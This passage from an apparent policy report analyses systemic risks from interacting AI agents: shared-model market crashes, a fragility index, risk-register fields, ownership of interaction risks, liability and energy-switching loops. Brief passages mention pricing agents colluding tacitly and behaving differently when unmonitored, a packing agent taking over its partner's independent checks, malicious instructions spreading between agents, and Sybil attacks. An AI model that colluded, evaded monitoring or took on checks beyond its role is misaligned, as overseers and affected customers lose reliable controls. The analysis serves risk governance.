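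### When does sharing a model matter?

A shared model may matter less to a market crash than these lists suggest. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. The market contains shares in 20 large US companies, with price movements drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. The agents normally hold 5% of the market, and about 80% of them use the same model provider, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

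Each agent predicts which shares will do well, based partly on its model, and trades on that prediction. It may also follow automatic safety rules. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Sales push a share's price down in proportion to the square root of the amount waiting for a buyer, so four times that amount doubles the fall.

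In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading pushed the market down by at least 1.41%. This figure was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market and 2.16% when they held 15%. It did not rise when more agents used the same model, even when all of them did. An agent usually sells one company's shares to buy another's, so agents making similar choices mostly moved money between companies. The whole market fell when the safety rules made many agents sell at the same time.

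Sharing a model mattered much more when the model was wrong. Kohli gave some agents falsely pessimistic information for five days and measured how far the market fell.

| Agents that received the false information | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|
| All agents, whatever their provider | About 1.2% to 1.3% |
| Those using a provider with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Those using a provider with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
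| Those using one of ten equal providers | 0.19% |

Using many providers limited the damage when one of them had a fault, but not when they all relied on the same false information.

The finding that a shared model doesn't cause market-wide selling depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that the model affects only an agent's opinions about shares, while the safety rules are the same for every provider. If real agents let a language model decide when to reduce risk, a shared model could easily make them all sell together. Kohli acknowledges that the simulated agents follow rules and don't run on language models.

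Other researchers are more worried about shared models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) treats a shared model as a risk that remains no matter how many agents use it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated markets, two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. This fits the earlier evidence on shared errors.

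Kohli also tested several controls. Using ten equal providers made no measurable difference to the worst market-wide falls. Giving agents different settings for their safety rules reduced these falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' daily trading reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* mentions varying the models' inputs as another possible remedy. But when Kohli added random variation to the agents' views, the agents traded far more. This cost clients money and, at the highest setting, made the worst falls 12% larger.

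The danger also depends on the type of crisis. Kohli replayed past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. They made the slower 2008 crash 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before the lowest point.

### An index built from totals

Kohli proposes a fragility index that authorities could calculate without knowing how each agent works:

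fragility = price sensitivity × volatility × √(agents' typical net trading) ÷ (1 − feedback).

Net trading is the agents' purchases minus their sales, as a share of the market's daily volume. Feedback measures how much further prices fall when agents respond to an initial fall. Suppose price sensitivity is 1, prices typically move 1% a day, and the agents' net trading is typically 4% of volume. If a 1% fall leads to sales that push prices down another 0.2%, feedback is 0.2 and the index is 1% × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25%.

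Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets, using the first half of each simulation to predict the worst falls in the second half. In the markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The feedback term added almost nothing. The average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large relative to the typical fall of 0.87%, so the index may be better for comparing markets than for setting a precise limit. All 240 markets ran on Kohli's own equations, and nobody knows how the index would perform in a real market.

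The index needs the total trading of agents on many platforms, which can't freely share their clients' records. Kohli's solution is to share only sums. Each platform rescales its clients' net trades so that a typical one counts as 1, with purchases positive and sales negative. If a million clients trade independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, leaving a typical total of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. If they all do the same thing, the total is about a million. In general, the average of the squared total is

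N + N(N − 1)ρ,

where N is the number of clients and ρ is the average correlation between two clients' trades. A correlation of just 0.01 would produce a typical total of about 100,000, a hundred times the figure for independent clients. An authority can therefore work backwards from the daily totals to the correlation.

Secure aggregation hides each platform's own total. For example, one platform adds a secret random number and another subtracts the same number, so neither figure is meaningful alone but their sum is correct. The system then adds a little random noise to hide any single client. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, Kohli's estimate of how independently the clients were trading was typically off by only 0.2%. But the noise triggered an automatic trading brake on an extra 23 days in every hundred. With ten million clients, it caused no extra stops.

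Someone would still have to require every platform to take part. A correlation measured in calm markets may also understate the risk. In a simulation for *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), several firms trained agents on overlapping data. Under stress, the correlation between their positions hardly changed, but the risk of simultaneous large losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The paper recommends that firms also tell supervisors which data and models they rely on.

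### Is this a sector-level register?

Financial authorities have most of what they need to keep a sector-level risk register, which covers all the organisations in one industry, but their entries for AI agents are incomplete.

| Field | What authorities have | What is missing for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Official accounts of herding, faster bank runs and shared suppliers | Detailed scenarios that name the types of agent involved |
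| Likelihood | Early simulations | An estimate of how often each scenario might happen |
| Impact | Stress tests for familiar crises | An official estimate of losses from herding or faster runs |
| Controls | Trading halts, extra capital, deposit insurance | Controls designed for agents |
| Risk owner | Bodies responsible for the stability of the whole system | A named owner for each type of agent risk |
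| Status | Regular public reports | Regular data on what agents are doing |
| Shared dependencies | Surveys and the EU's supplier registers | The model and data behind each agent |

Cyber risk has the most complete entry. The ESRB raised its rating for systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June and published a warning on the implications for authorities and firms, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). An authority could rate herding the same way, though with less evidence.

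Authorities would not fill the gaps by adding up firms' own assessments. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that every trading agent can pass its own audit while the market remains fragile, because the agents respond to the same events. Even full access to the agents might not be enough, because people may be unable to understand their decision rules, as Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*. The paper recommends keeping some markets separate as a human fallback. If people cannot understand the rules, authorities will learn more from what agents buy and sell than from firms' descriptions of how the agents work.

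Some of the relevant agents are also outside a financial regulator's reach. A bank's supervisor can tell the bank to check who is giving it instructions, but has little power over an agent that a customer runs on a phone. Financial rules mostly apply to AI developers only when they supply regulated firms. The developer of a chatbot that millions of people ask when to sell their shares may have no contract with a bank or broker.

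A financial authority is also responsible for only some kinds of harm. The Financial Policy Committee would consider a medicine shortage only if it threatened banks, insurers or markets. The competition authority is responsible for high glove prices if the agents' behaviour is illegal, but otherwise there may be no responsible authority.

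## Which party should hold which risk?

The main candidates for holding interaction risks are the developer, the deployer, the platform operator, the industry regulator and a national AI body. An industry regulator such as a financial authority can take charge of the risk that AI agents cause a market crash, but not the risk that they leave a clinic without antibiotics.

A body can hold a register entry as an owner or as a steward. An owner has the authority to manage the risk. A steward keeps the entry up to date and coordinates the response, without controlling every cause of the risk. Some interaction risks have no possible owner, so a steward may be the best available holder.

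### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Coding agents that work on a company's private software | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Each organisation governs its own agents under shared rules | Sellers' agents on an online marketplace | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared rules |
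| Open environments | Nobody governs the whole | An agent that deals with strangers' agents on the web | Each organisation for its own agent, and groups that cooperate voluntarily |

An agent's tier depends on where its organisation chooses to use it, not on how capable it is. The hospital group's ordering agent is under singular governance when it deals with the group's own stockroom agent. It is under federated governance when it orders from the wholesaler's agent under rules that cover both. If the hospital group lets it search the web for cheaper suppliers, it enters an open environment. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before.

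Under singular governance, the main risks are misunderstandings between agents and errors that spread. Without anyone else's permission, the organisation can make its agents exchange information in fixed fields instead of free text, use a mixture of models, or save checkpoints so it can return to a point before the error.

Federated governance involves organisations whose interests may conflict. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because they share a framework. A framework for agents would include conditions of entry, a way to settle disputes, and shared services such as identity checks and monitoring. The hospital group and the wholesaler probably have only part of this. Their supply contract may cover prices and deliveries but not agents.

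In an open environment, an organisation can limit its agent to narrow tasks and a few tools, or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call the second approach "polycentric governance". It requires identity registers, reputation systems and tool registries, which are not yet widely established and which attackers can exploit. In a "Sybil attack", for example, one agent poses as many, and its false identities vouch for one another. Limiting each person to one credential would make this harder, but somebody would have to issue the credentials.

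Reid and colleagues also look for gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close. The clearest gaps are in monitoring agents across many companies and in stopping a failure that has spread across several platforms. The researchers make no policy recommendations, so they don't say who should fill these gaps. They also don't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, because they assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in each interaction.

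### The case for and against each candidate

A developer can fix a fault in its model once for all its customers, so it is the natural party to hold that risk. But it sees little of how deployers use the model, including the instructions they write. Fish and colleagues raised or lowered the prices agents set just by rewording their instructions. A developer can cut off a customer that reaches the model through its servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If two agents run on different developers' models, neither developer controls the interaction.

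Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions and limits, partly because dismissal and legal liability don't deter software. The deployer is usually the best choice because it sets its agent's instructions and spending limits and can usually switch the agent off within minutes. But it doesn't control other companies' agents, rarely sees the whole pattern of interactions and may gain little from preventing the harm.

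A platform operator can see every transaction on its platform and change the rules for all the agents there at once, for example by limiting how often they change their prices. This makes it a strong candidate to hold risks that stay on one platform. But many agents interact without a platform or use several, and an operator that earns a commission may not want to discourage sales.

Sector regulators know their industry and can demand information and order changes, but supply chains often cross the boundaries between regulators. In England, the Care Quality Commission regulates hospitals, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency licenses medicine wholesalers. Neither regulates both companies in the antibiotic example. The health department, which deals with medicine shortages, is better placed to look at both.

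A national AI body could compare incidents in different industries and notice when the same model was involved. But it would know less about antibiotics than the health department, and it may have no power over deployers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI models but is not a regulator. A national body would also have far too many entries to manage well if it tried to hold every interaction risk in the country.

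### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was responsible for addressing each of the AI Risk Repository's 24 risk categories, including multi-agent risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated responsibility only for risks they knew about, and 109 reported expertise in multi-agent risks.

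They rated seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- obligation: how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk
- capability: how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so
- causal influence: how far it causes or contributes to the harm

Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and "governance actors" did for most of them. People affected by AI decisions, such as the clinic's patients, mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One panellist argued that these people lack the power to reduce the risks, so giving them responsibility would misplace accountability.

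The general pattern supports a large role for developers and public authorities, but it doesn't settle who should hold an interaction risk. The category of governance actors combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the experts could not choose between an industry's regulator and a national AI body. Platform operators had no category of their own. The closest one that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines is the "infrastructure provider", which supplies computing power, cloud services or data.

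Combining three things in one rating also hides the reasons for it. An expert might give the wholesaler a 3 for the antibiotic shortage because its delivery rule helped cause it, and give a model developer a 3 because its engineers could detect such loops, even though only the wholesaler could change the rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should. Their definition of capability also omits legal authority, which an owner needs.

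The panel included few people from the groups it rated most responsible. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Most of the panel was therefore assigning responsibility to groups they didn't belong to, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong.

Some disagreements were about values, so more evidence might not resolve them. One panellist considered infrastructure providers highly responsible for multi-agent risks because they could require authentication when agents send sensitive requests to outside tools. Saeri and colleagues point out that whether others agree depends partly on how much they blame a distant cause compared with an immediate one.

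Another panellist objected to giving governance actors a high rating for fraud, comparing it to saying that "judges are responsible for crimes being committed". The panellist argued that a regulator is responsible for making others address the risk, not for addressing it directly, and asked whether a regulator that was also responsible for the risk would need its own regulator.

This is a good argument against naming a regulator as owner when a company can control the risk. It is weaker for harms that are no one's fault, because a judge needs a defendant. In the antibiotic shortage, both companies may have followed every rule. The regulator is then more like a highway authority whose junction causes crashes between careful drivers. The authority didn't cause any particular crash, but only it can redesign the junction.

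Several parties can provide useful layers of protection, but Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can end up that none of them takes it. This is a reason to name one holder for each entry, even if others do most of the work.

### Liability when several agents contribute

Courts may have to decide who pays for a harm even if nobody was assigned the risk. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault.

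Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that such laws are designed for a single AI system. Suppose a travel company's agent sends a hotel search to a second company's agent, which passes the payment to a third company's agent, and the traveller is charged for two hotels. No person chose this combination of agents, and the travel company may not know that the third one was involved.

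Product liability law has rules for products assembled from several companies' parts, but these assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. Here, the agents chose one another while working. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the travel company's agent had "assembled" a product it never specified.

A court might instead compare the agents to employees, whose employers are liable for what they do at work. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when an agent delegates a task to another company's agent. Srinivasan may overstate the problem, because employers can be liable for acts they never specifically approved. The court would still need to decide which company was the payment agent's "employer".

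A court could also hold all three companies liable as joint wrongdoers. To do this fairly, it would need to know what each agent contributed, but companies often keep no record of the messages between agents. Srinivasan therefore proposes that regulators require a log of every hand-over, including the instructions, the output and the agent's developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, so that anyone reading the log could tell whose agent it describes.

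Finally, Srinivasan wants legislators to decide how to divide liability and suggests three possible rules. Their effects differ most when one company can't pay. Suppose a larger failure costs a customer £90,000. A court assigns 20% of the fault to the travel company, 50% to the hotel-search company and 30% to the payment company, but the hotel-search company is bankrupt.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
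| Joint and several liability | The customer can recover all £90,000 from either remaining company, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Proportional liability | The travel company pays £18,000 and the payment company £27,000, so the customer loses £45,000 |
| Presumption against the developer of the agent that organised the task | That developer is primarily responsible unless it can show that it shouldn't be |

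Joint and several liability gives companies a strong reason to check which companies' agents their own agents deal with, but a company could end up paying for a failure it had little power to prevent. Proportional liability avoids this, but depends on evidence that is often missing. The presumption makes it easier for the customer to bring a claim, though it could be unfair to the developer if the travel company's instructions caused the failure.

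None of these rules would clearly help the clinic that ran out of antibiotics. They divide liability after a court has found somebody liable, and the hospital group and wholesaler may both have acted reasonably. The rules also wouldn't clearly help in the case of the glove wholesalers if their agents' pricing is legal. Liability can give companies a reason to manage their risks, but someone still needs to own the risk of harms that involve no legal wrong.

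### A rule for placing entries

One possible rule is to give an entry to the narrowest body with authority over all the interacting agents, and to put a linked entry in each participant's register. That body would have the power to act, and choosing the narrowest one keeps the entry close to people who understand the agents. The linked entries leave each participant in charge of its own controls. As on European railways, the holder should have to accept the entry before anyone treats the risk as under control.

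Companies can also create a body to hold a shared risk. The hospital group and the wholesaler could set up a joint committee with the power to cap orders when stocks are low. The committee would hold the entry for the ordering loop, and each company would record its own agent's rule. Without such an agreement, the health department would be the most likely holder.

### One firm's warehouse agents

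Suppose a retailer has one agent that packs orders and another that checks them. When the packing agent has nothing to pack, it starts doing the checks, much like the packing agent that took over its partner's work in the simulation by Huang and colleagues. Orders still leave on time, but they no longer get an independent check.

The head of warehouse operations should hold the entry because they have authority over both agents. If the packing and quality departments run their agents separately, the first manager above both departments should hold it. Each department keeps a linked entry about its own agent. The manager can solve the problem by removing the packing agent's permission to approve orders.

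The rule works less well if the retailer rents the agents from a supplier. The retailer can switch them off, but it may not be able to inspect their instructions or know when the supplier changes the model. It would need a contract that gave it advance notice of changes and access to the logs.

The person with the authority to fix a problem also may not be motivated to fix it. If the retailer's agents schedule too many deliveries for eight in the morning, lorries may queue outside a nearby school. The head of operations could easily change the schedule, but might not prioritise it because the retailer loses nothing. Even though the rule assigns the risk to someone who can act, the school may still need the local council to make them do it.

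### Sellers' agents on a marketplace

If the two glove wholesalers sell through the same online marketplace, the marketplace's operator holds the entry on tacit collusion under the rule. The operator can compare both agents' prices, limit how often they change and suspend an agent that breaks the rules. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them, which could reveal a capacity for secret coordination. The wholesalers' linked entries would describe how their own agents respond to a price cut. Because of competition law, the wholesalers should share this information with the operator but not with each other.

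The operator's incentives depend on how it charges. When both wholesalers raise their price from £1.47 to £1.92, their combined sales fall from 94 boxes a week to 73, but their revenue stays at about £140. An operator that takes a 10% commission therefore earns about £14 a week either way and has almost no financial reason to intervene. If it charged 10p a box instead, its income would fall from £9.40 to £7.30, giving it a reason to want lower prices. An operator that also sold its own gloves might prefer higher prices.

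The operator could also be accused of fixing prices itself if it told both wholesalers what to charge. It is safer to change the conditions that help agents collude, for example by delaying the information they receive about each other's prices.

Under the rule, the holder changes if the wholesalers sell on several marketplaces. Each operator then sees only part of the market, so the entry should go to the competition authority. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is a plausible holder because it can investigate a market and order changes even if no company has broken the law. An authority that can act only against illegal conduct could at most be a steward if the agents' pricing is legal.

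### Consumer agents on the open web

In the earlier example of overbooked restaurants, suppose 200 people's AI assistants each book three tables for the same evening. The diners use 200 tables, and the other 400 stay empty.

If all the restaurants use one booking service, the service can hold the entry and limit each customer to one booking per evening. But if they take bookings through their own websites, no private body has authority over all the assistants. A government could pass a law, but empty tables are too minor a problem for a national AI body. Diners also don't keep risk registers, so there would be no linked entries.

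In this case, the restaurants may not need another party to hold the risk, because they can do the most to prevent the harm they suffer. Any of them can charge a £10 deposit that customers lose if they don't turn up. If an assistant booked three tables and its user went to only one, the user would lose £20. However, some diners might switch to restaurants that don't charge deposits.

The risk of a malicious instruction spreading between consumers' agents is hard to assign to any one party. The victims may not know they have been attacked, and one careful user can't protect the rest. No single developer or platform could stop the spread, and a national authority would have little power over agents abroad.

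A national cybersecurity agency could still act as steward. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already publishes warnings about flaws in ordinary software and helps coordinate the response to serious attacks, although it can't force people to update their home computers. It could do something similar for attacks on agents. The entry should list the agency as steward and leave the owner field empty, so that the government can see where it may need to create new authority. Naming an owner without the necessary power would hide that gap.

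### Agents that share a model

The rule also gives a poor answer for common-cause failures. The hundred firms that rely on the same model may be in different industries, so only a national body could have authority over all their agents, but the model's developer is the one that can repair the model. The rule works better if the holder can have authority over something all the agents depend on instead of over the agents.

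Even then, the developer can't manage the whole risk. If the developer halved the chance of a shared fault, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall from £1.8 million a year to £900,000, but all hundred firms could still fail on one day, at a cost of £50 million. If half the firms moved to an unrelated, equally reliable model, shared failures would happen about twice as often, but each would affect only 50 firms and cost at most about £25 million.

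The developer should own the risk of a fault in its model. A regulator, or a national AI body if the firms span several industries, should be the steward for the risk that too many firms depend on that model. The developer is a poor choice of steward because the obvious way to reduce this risk is for some of the developer's customers to leave. Since these are separate jobs, the two risks probably need separate entries.

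## What would a shared register contain, and would it work?

A regulator acting as steward for the hundred firms with a shared model would need to know which firms rely on it, what early trouble looks like, and who can act before a failure spreads. NIST's twelve-field template has no fields for most of this information. A register of interaction risks would need about eight more, shown here for the antibiotic shortage.

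| Extra field | What it holds | Antibiotic shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of agent | The types of agent involved | Hospitals' ordering agents; wholesalers' delivery-time agents |
| Channel | How one agent's action reaches another | Orders and quoted delivery times |
| Shared dependencies | Models, data or supplies that several parties rely on | The wholesaler's stock |
| Warning indicator | A measurement, and the level that should prompt action | Quoted delivery times double while patients' demand is steady |
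| Who can halt it | Who can stop the process, and how fast | Either company, within minutes |
| Steward | Who keeps the entry up to date and coordinates the response | The health department |
| Linked entries | Related entries in the participants' own registers | The hospital group's ordering rule; the wholesaler's delivery rule |
| Strength of evidence | Whether the entry rests on argument, tests or real incidents | Argument only |

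The entry names classes of agent because individual agents come and go too quickly to list. The halting field includes a time because a control is useful only if it works faster than the harm. Either company could stop the ordering loop in minutes, and a cycle of the loop takes weeks, so they would have plenty of time once somebody noticed. If agents completed a loop in an hour and the only party able to stop them needed a month, that delay would matter more than the likelihood score.

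Strength of evidence needs its own field because a 5% likelihood based on a year of transactions deserves more trust than a 5% guess.

The warning level may have to stay confidential. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the levels that trigger limits on a shared resource, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

### A complete entry: agents that switch energy supplier

Reid and colleagues briefly describe a market, such as energy or insurance, in which many households use agents to look for the cheapest seller. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a mass of agents switch to it. When it raises its price in response to the surge, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

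In Great Britain, the damage could be serious because of how suppliers buy energy. *Decision on Market Stabilisation Charge licence condition* (2026), from the energy regulator Ofgem, explains that a price cap protects households on default tariffs, and that responsible suppliers buy those households' energy for the next quarter in advance. If wholesale prices then fall sharply, new fixed tariffs become cheaper than the cap, customers leave, and their old suppliers have to sell the surplus energy at a loss. When a supplier fails, other customers may have to pay some of the cost.

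Ofgem is concerned about customers switching in large numbers, which agents could do faster. The entry below combines the two problems. Its warning level and impact estimate are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 7 |
| Priority | Moderate; review every six months |
| Description | Wholesale prices fall, and one supplier offers a fixed tariff well below the price cap. Millions of households' agents switch to it within days. It raises its price, rivals cut theirs to win customers back, and the agents switch again. Suppliers sell surplus energy at a loss. One fails, and other households pay part of the cost |
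| Category | No-fault harm; destabilising dynamics |
| Likelihood | Not yet estimated |
| Impact | Suppliers lose £110 million in the first round of switching |
| Exposure | Not calculated, because the likelihood is unknown |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Unknown; includes savings that households lose or receive later |
| Response description | Spread agents' switches over time; make suppliers that gain customers compensate those that lose them |
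| Risk owner | None for the whole loop; each supplier owns its pricing rule |
| Status | Open; the compensation charge is available but not active |
| Classes of agent | Households' agents that can switch supplier; suppliers' pricing agents |
| Channel | Published tariffs; the agents need not exchange messages |
| Shared dependencies | Price comparison websites; a few AI models; the price cap, which changes every three months |
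| Warning indicator | More than half of one day's switches go to a single supplier |
| Who can halt it | Nobody quickly; Ofgem can activate the charge after a consultation |
| Steward | Ofgem |
| Linked entries | Suppliers' entries on pricing and lost customers; agent providers' entries on mass switching |
| Strength of evidence | Fairly good that mass switching can hurt suppliers; weak that agents will cause it |

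The impact estimate starts with the number of households on default tariffs, which Ofgem's *Energy price cap will rise by 4% from October 2026* (2026) puts at about 22 million. Suppose agents switch a tenth of these households, suppliers have already bought £200 of energy for each one, and wholesale prices have fallen by 25%. The suppliers lose 2.2 million × £200 × 25%, or £110 million. Much of this is a transfer to the households that switch, which save money. The main reason to keep the entry is the cost to everyone else if a supplier fails, which is harder to estimate.

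The priority is only moderate because few agents can do this yet. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, found in March that early shopping agents could search, compare and, with the user's confirmation, start simple actions. It says agents could plausibly develop to constantly monitor offers and act on them.

Ofgem's *Decision on changes to market stabilisation charge* (2022) already sets out the compensation charge. It applied once wholesale prices were 10% below the level assumed in the price cap, and it covered 85% of the further loss. In the example, the loss is £50 a household, of which £30 comes after the first 10% fall, so the new supplier would pay the old one £25.50.

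Ofgem let the charge lapse in 2024. In May 2026, 40 days after the consultation opened, it restored its power to use the charge but did not activate it. Ofgem would have to consult again before activating the charge. That consultation would not have the same legal timetable, but agents might still have switched several times before the charge took effect. The charge also depends on a fall in wholesale prices, so it would not restrain agents that chase small discounts when those prices are stable.

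Controls on switching also have a drawback. A price comparison website told Ofgem that switching is the main way for customers to control their bills. Ofgem accepted that the charge would reduce savings but said they would still be significant. It also argued that when prices fall sharply, one customer's switch can harm others. If agents made switching effortless, both arguments would become stronger.

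### Where the data would come from

Some of the information is already public. Ofgem's *Retail market indicators* include monthly switching figures, which show that the number of switches fell by an average of 2.1% across gas and electricity in August 2026. But agents could switch several times in a month, so the warning indicator would need daily figures. It would also need to distinguish switches made by agents from those made by people.

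Agent identifiers could do that. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares them to the system that tracks ships' positions, owners and past routes. The comparison is helpful, but it makes tracking agents look easier than it is, because agents can be copied, unlike ships. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people can clone an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, so an identifier must record the agent's ancestry.

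Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 specialists. An agent's owner registers it with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate. A shop can see that someone is responsible for the agent without learning who, and can ask the registry for more information when the stakes are high. The agent also has a profile with a "bill of materials" that lists its underlying models, test results and provider.

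A steward could ask the registry how many energy-switching agents run on each model, without asking for their owners' names. But Reid and colleagues note that no widely trusted body issues identifiers for agents. Companies can issue them to agents on their own platforms, while people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious place to get them. The count would miss some agents, perhaps including those with the least careful owners.

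Incident reports would show what has already gone wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations in a shared marketplace should have to report incidents to one another, because a failure that ends inside one company may be invisible to the rest. Each company would sign the log of its own agents' actions, which commits the company to its account of what they did but doesn't prove that the actions happened.

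As in aviation, reports help only if someone notices a problem. A household whose agent has switched three times in a month may be pleased with the savings and see nothing to report. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* calls for coordinated reporting and for monitoring groups of agents, especially where an incident is subtle and has no single point of failure.

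The most useful tool for shared dependencies may be the "ecosystem graph", which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each point in the graph is a dataset, a model or an application, and an arrow connects it to whatever relies on it. To see how far a fault could spread, a reader follows the arrows outward from the faulty item.

Suppose 40 of the hundred firms use a model directly, and another 35 buy agents from a supplier that built them on the same model. Those 35 firms may not know they depend on it, but the arrows lead to all 75. The other 25 use a different model, but if all hundred agents read prices from one website, a fault in the website reaches every firm.

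Such a graph shows what agents rely on but doesn't show which agents affect one another. The hospital's and wholesaler's agents, for example, might share no components. A register would also need arrows for orders, prices and messages, and would have to include the firms that use each application. Much of that information is private and could change every week.

### How to estimate the likelihood

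The 2025 guidance by Reid and colleagues covers agents that belong to one organisation, but most of its methods could also work for a shared risk. They recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes more people to possible harm:

1. Simulation, in which the real agents act in an invented environment.
2. A sandbox, with realistic conditions but no effect on the outside world.
3. A small pilot with extra controls and supervision.
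4. Full use, with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

If two stages give different results, the testers should find out why before they continue.

A simulation includes the agents, the environment, the links between agents and any controls. Testers can change one part at a time, for example by adding agents until the group's behaviour suddenly changes. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen with energy suppliers.

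Suppose there are two suppliers, and each £1 difference in their prices moves m% of all customers to the cheaper one every week. For each 1% of customers that move, the supplier that gains them raises its price by £r, and the other cuts its price by £r. Then

next week's price gap = (1 − 2mr) × this week's price gap.

If r is 2 and m is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 60% of its size each week, from £10 to £6 to £3.60. If agents make customers six times as responsive, m is 0.6 and the multiplier is −1.4. Because the multiplier is negative, the cheaper supplier becomes the more expensive one each week, and customers switch back and forth as the gap grows from £10 to £14 to £19.60. With r at 2, the gap grows each week once m passes 0.5.

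In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to dampen the loop and give people time to respond. But in the same model, if every switch took effect exactly a week late, growing swings would begin at m = 0.25 instead of 0.5, because agents would be reacting to old prices. Spreading the switches out would work better. If a random third of the agents could act each week, and each checked the current price first, m would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the £10 gap would shrink to £2 within a week.

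Real suppliers and agents would behave less neatly, so tests need to use the actual agents. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 guidance that changing an agent's instructions or tools effectively creates a different agent. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so each test needs many repetitions. Even after 200 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately disrupting the system, for example by adding a faulty agent or cutting off a source of information.

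The guidance converts a simulated failure rate into a real-world estimate by multiplying it by a safety factor. Suppose the switching loop appears in 50 of 1,000 simulated years that start with a sharp fall in wholesale prices, and such a fall happens about once every five years. The annual likelihood is 5% × 20%, or 1%. With a safety factor of five, the likelihood entered in the register would be 5%.

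The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. Reid and colleagues advise a small factor for a well-tested simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex market. The method works only for fairly rare failures, since a 30% failure rate multiplied by five would give 150%.

A pilot would add little in this case. A few thousand households can switch together without moving a supplier's prices, so the loop might not appear until millions of people use such agents. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervision in a pilot can also hide problems.

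A realistic simulation would need agents from several companies. The 2026 report therefore proposes joint tests, in which companies put their agents into a shared sandbox and all see the results. It says several initiatives are developing such environments, and cites a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Until these environments are ready, companies will have to rely on stand-ins for each other's agents.

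Even a good joint test goes out of date. The report gives the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of others and faces dozens six months later. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also treats evaluating interacting agents as an unsolved research problem, particularly when their goals partly conflict. It recommends continued monitoring after release but warns that this is expensive, and that grants alone are unlikely to pay for independent evaluators.

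### The September 2026 memo

Many of the pieces of a shared register appear in a memo by the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It builds on a workshop of 40 experts that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the announcement of 2 September 2026, lists five areas for action:

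- Identify: standard agent IDs, registries of models and other ways to trace who is responsible
- Evaluate: tests and sandboxes for how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems
- Report: ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures
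- Incentivise: liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward careful behaviour

A shared risk register is not one of the five, but the first four would supply much of its data. Identification would help fill in the classes of agent and their shared dependencies. Evaluation would improve the estimate of likelihood, monitoring would provide the warning indicator, and incident reports would strengthen the evidence. The fifth, incentives, matters because most companies would gain little from filling in the register. A hospital group could create an incentive by buying agents only from suppliers that agreed to contribute.

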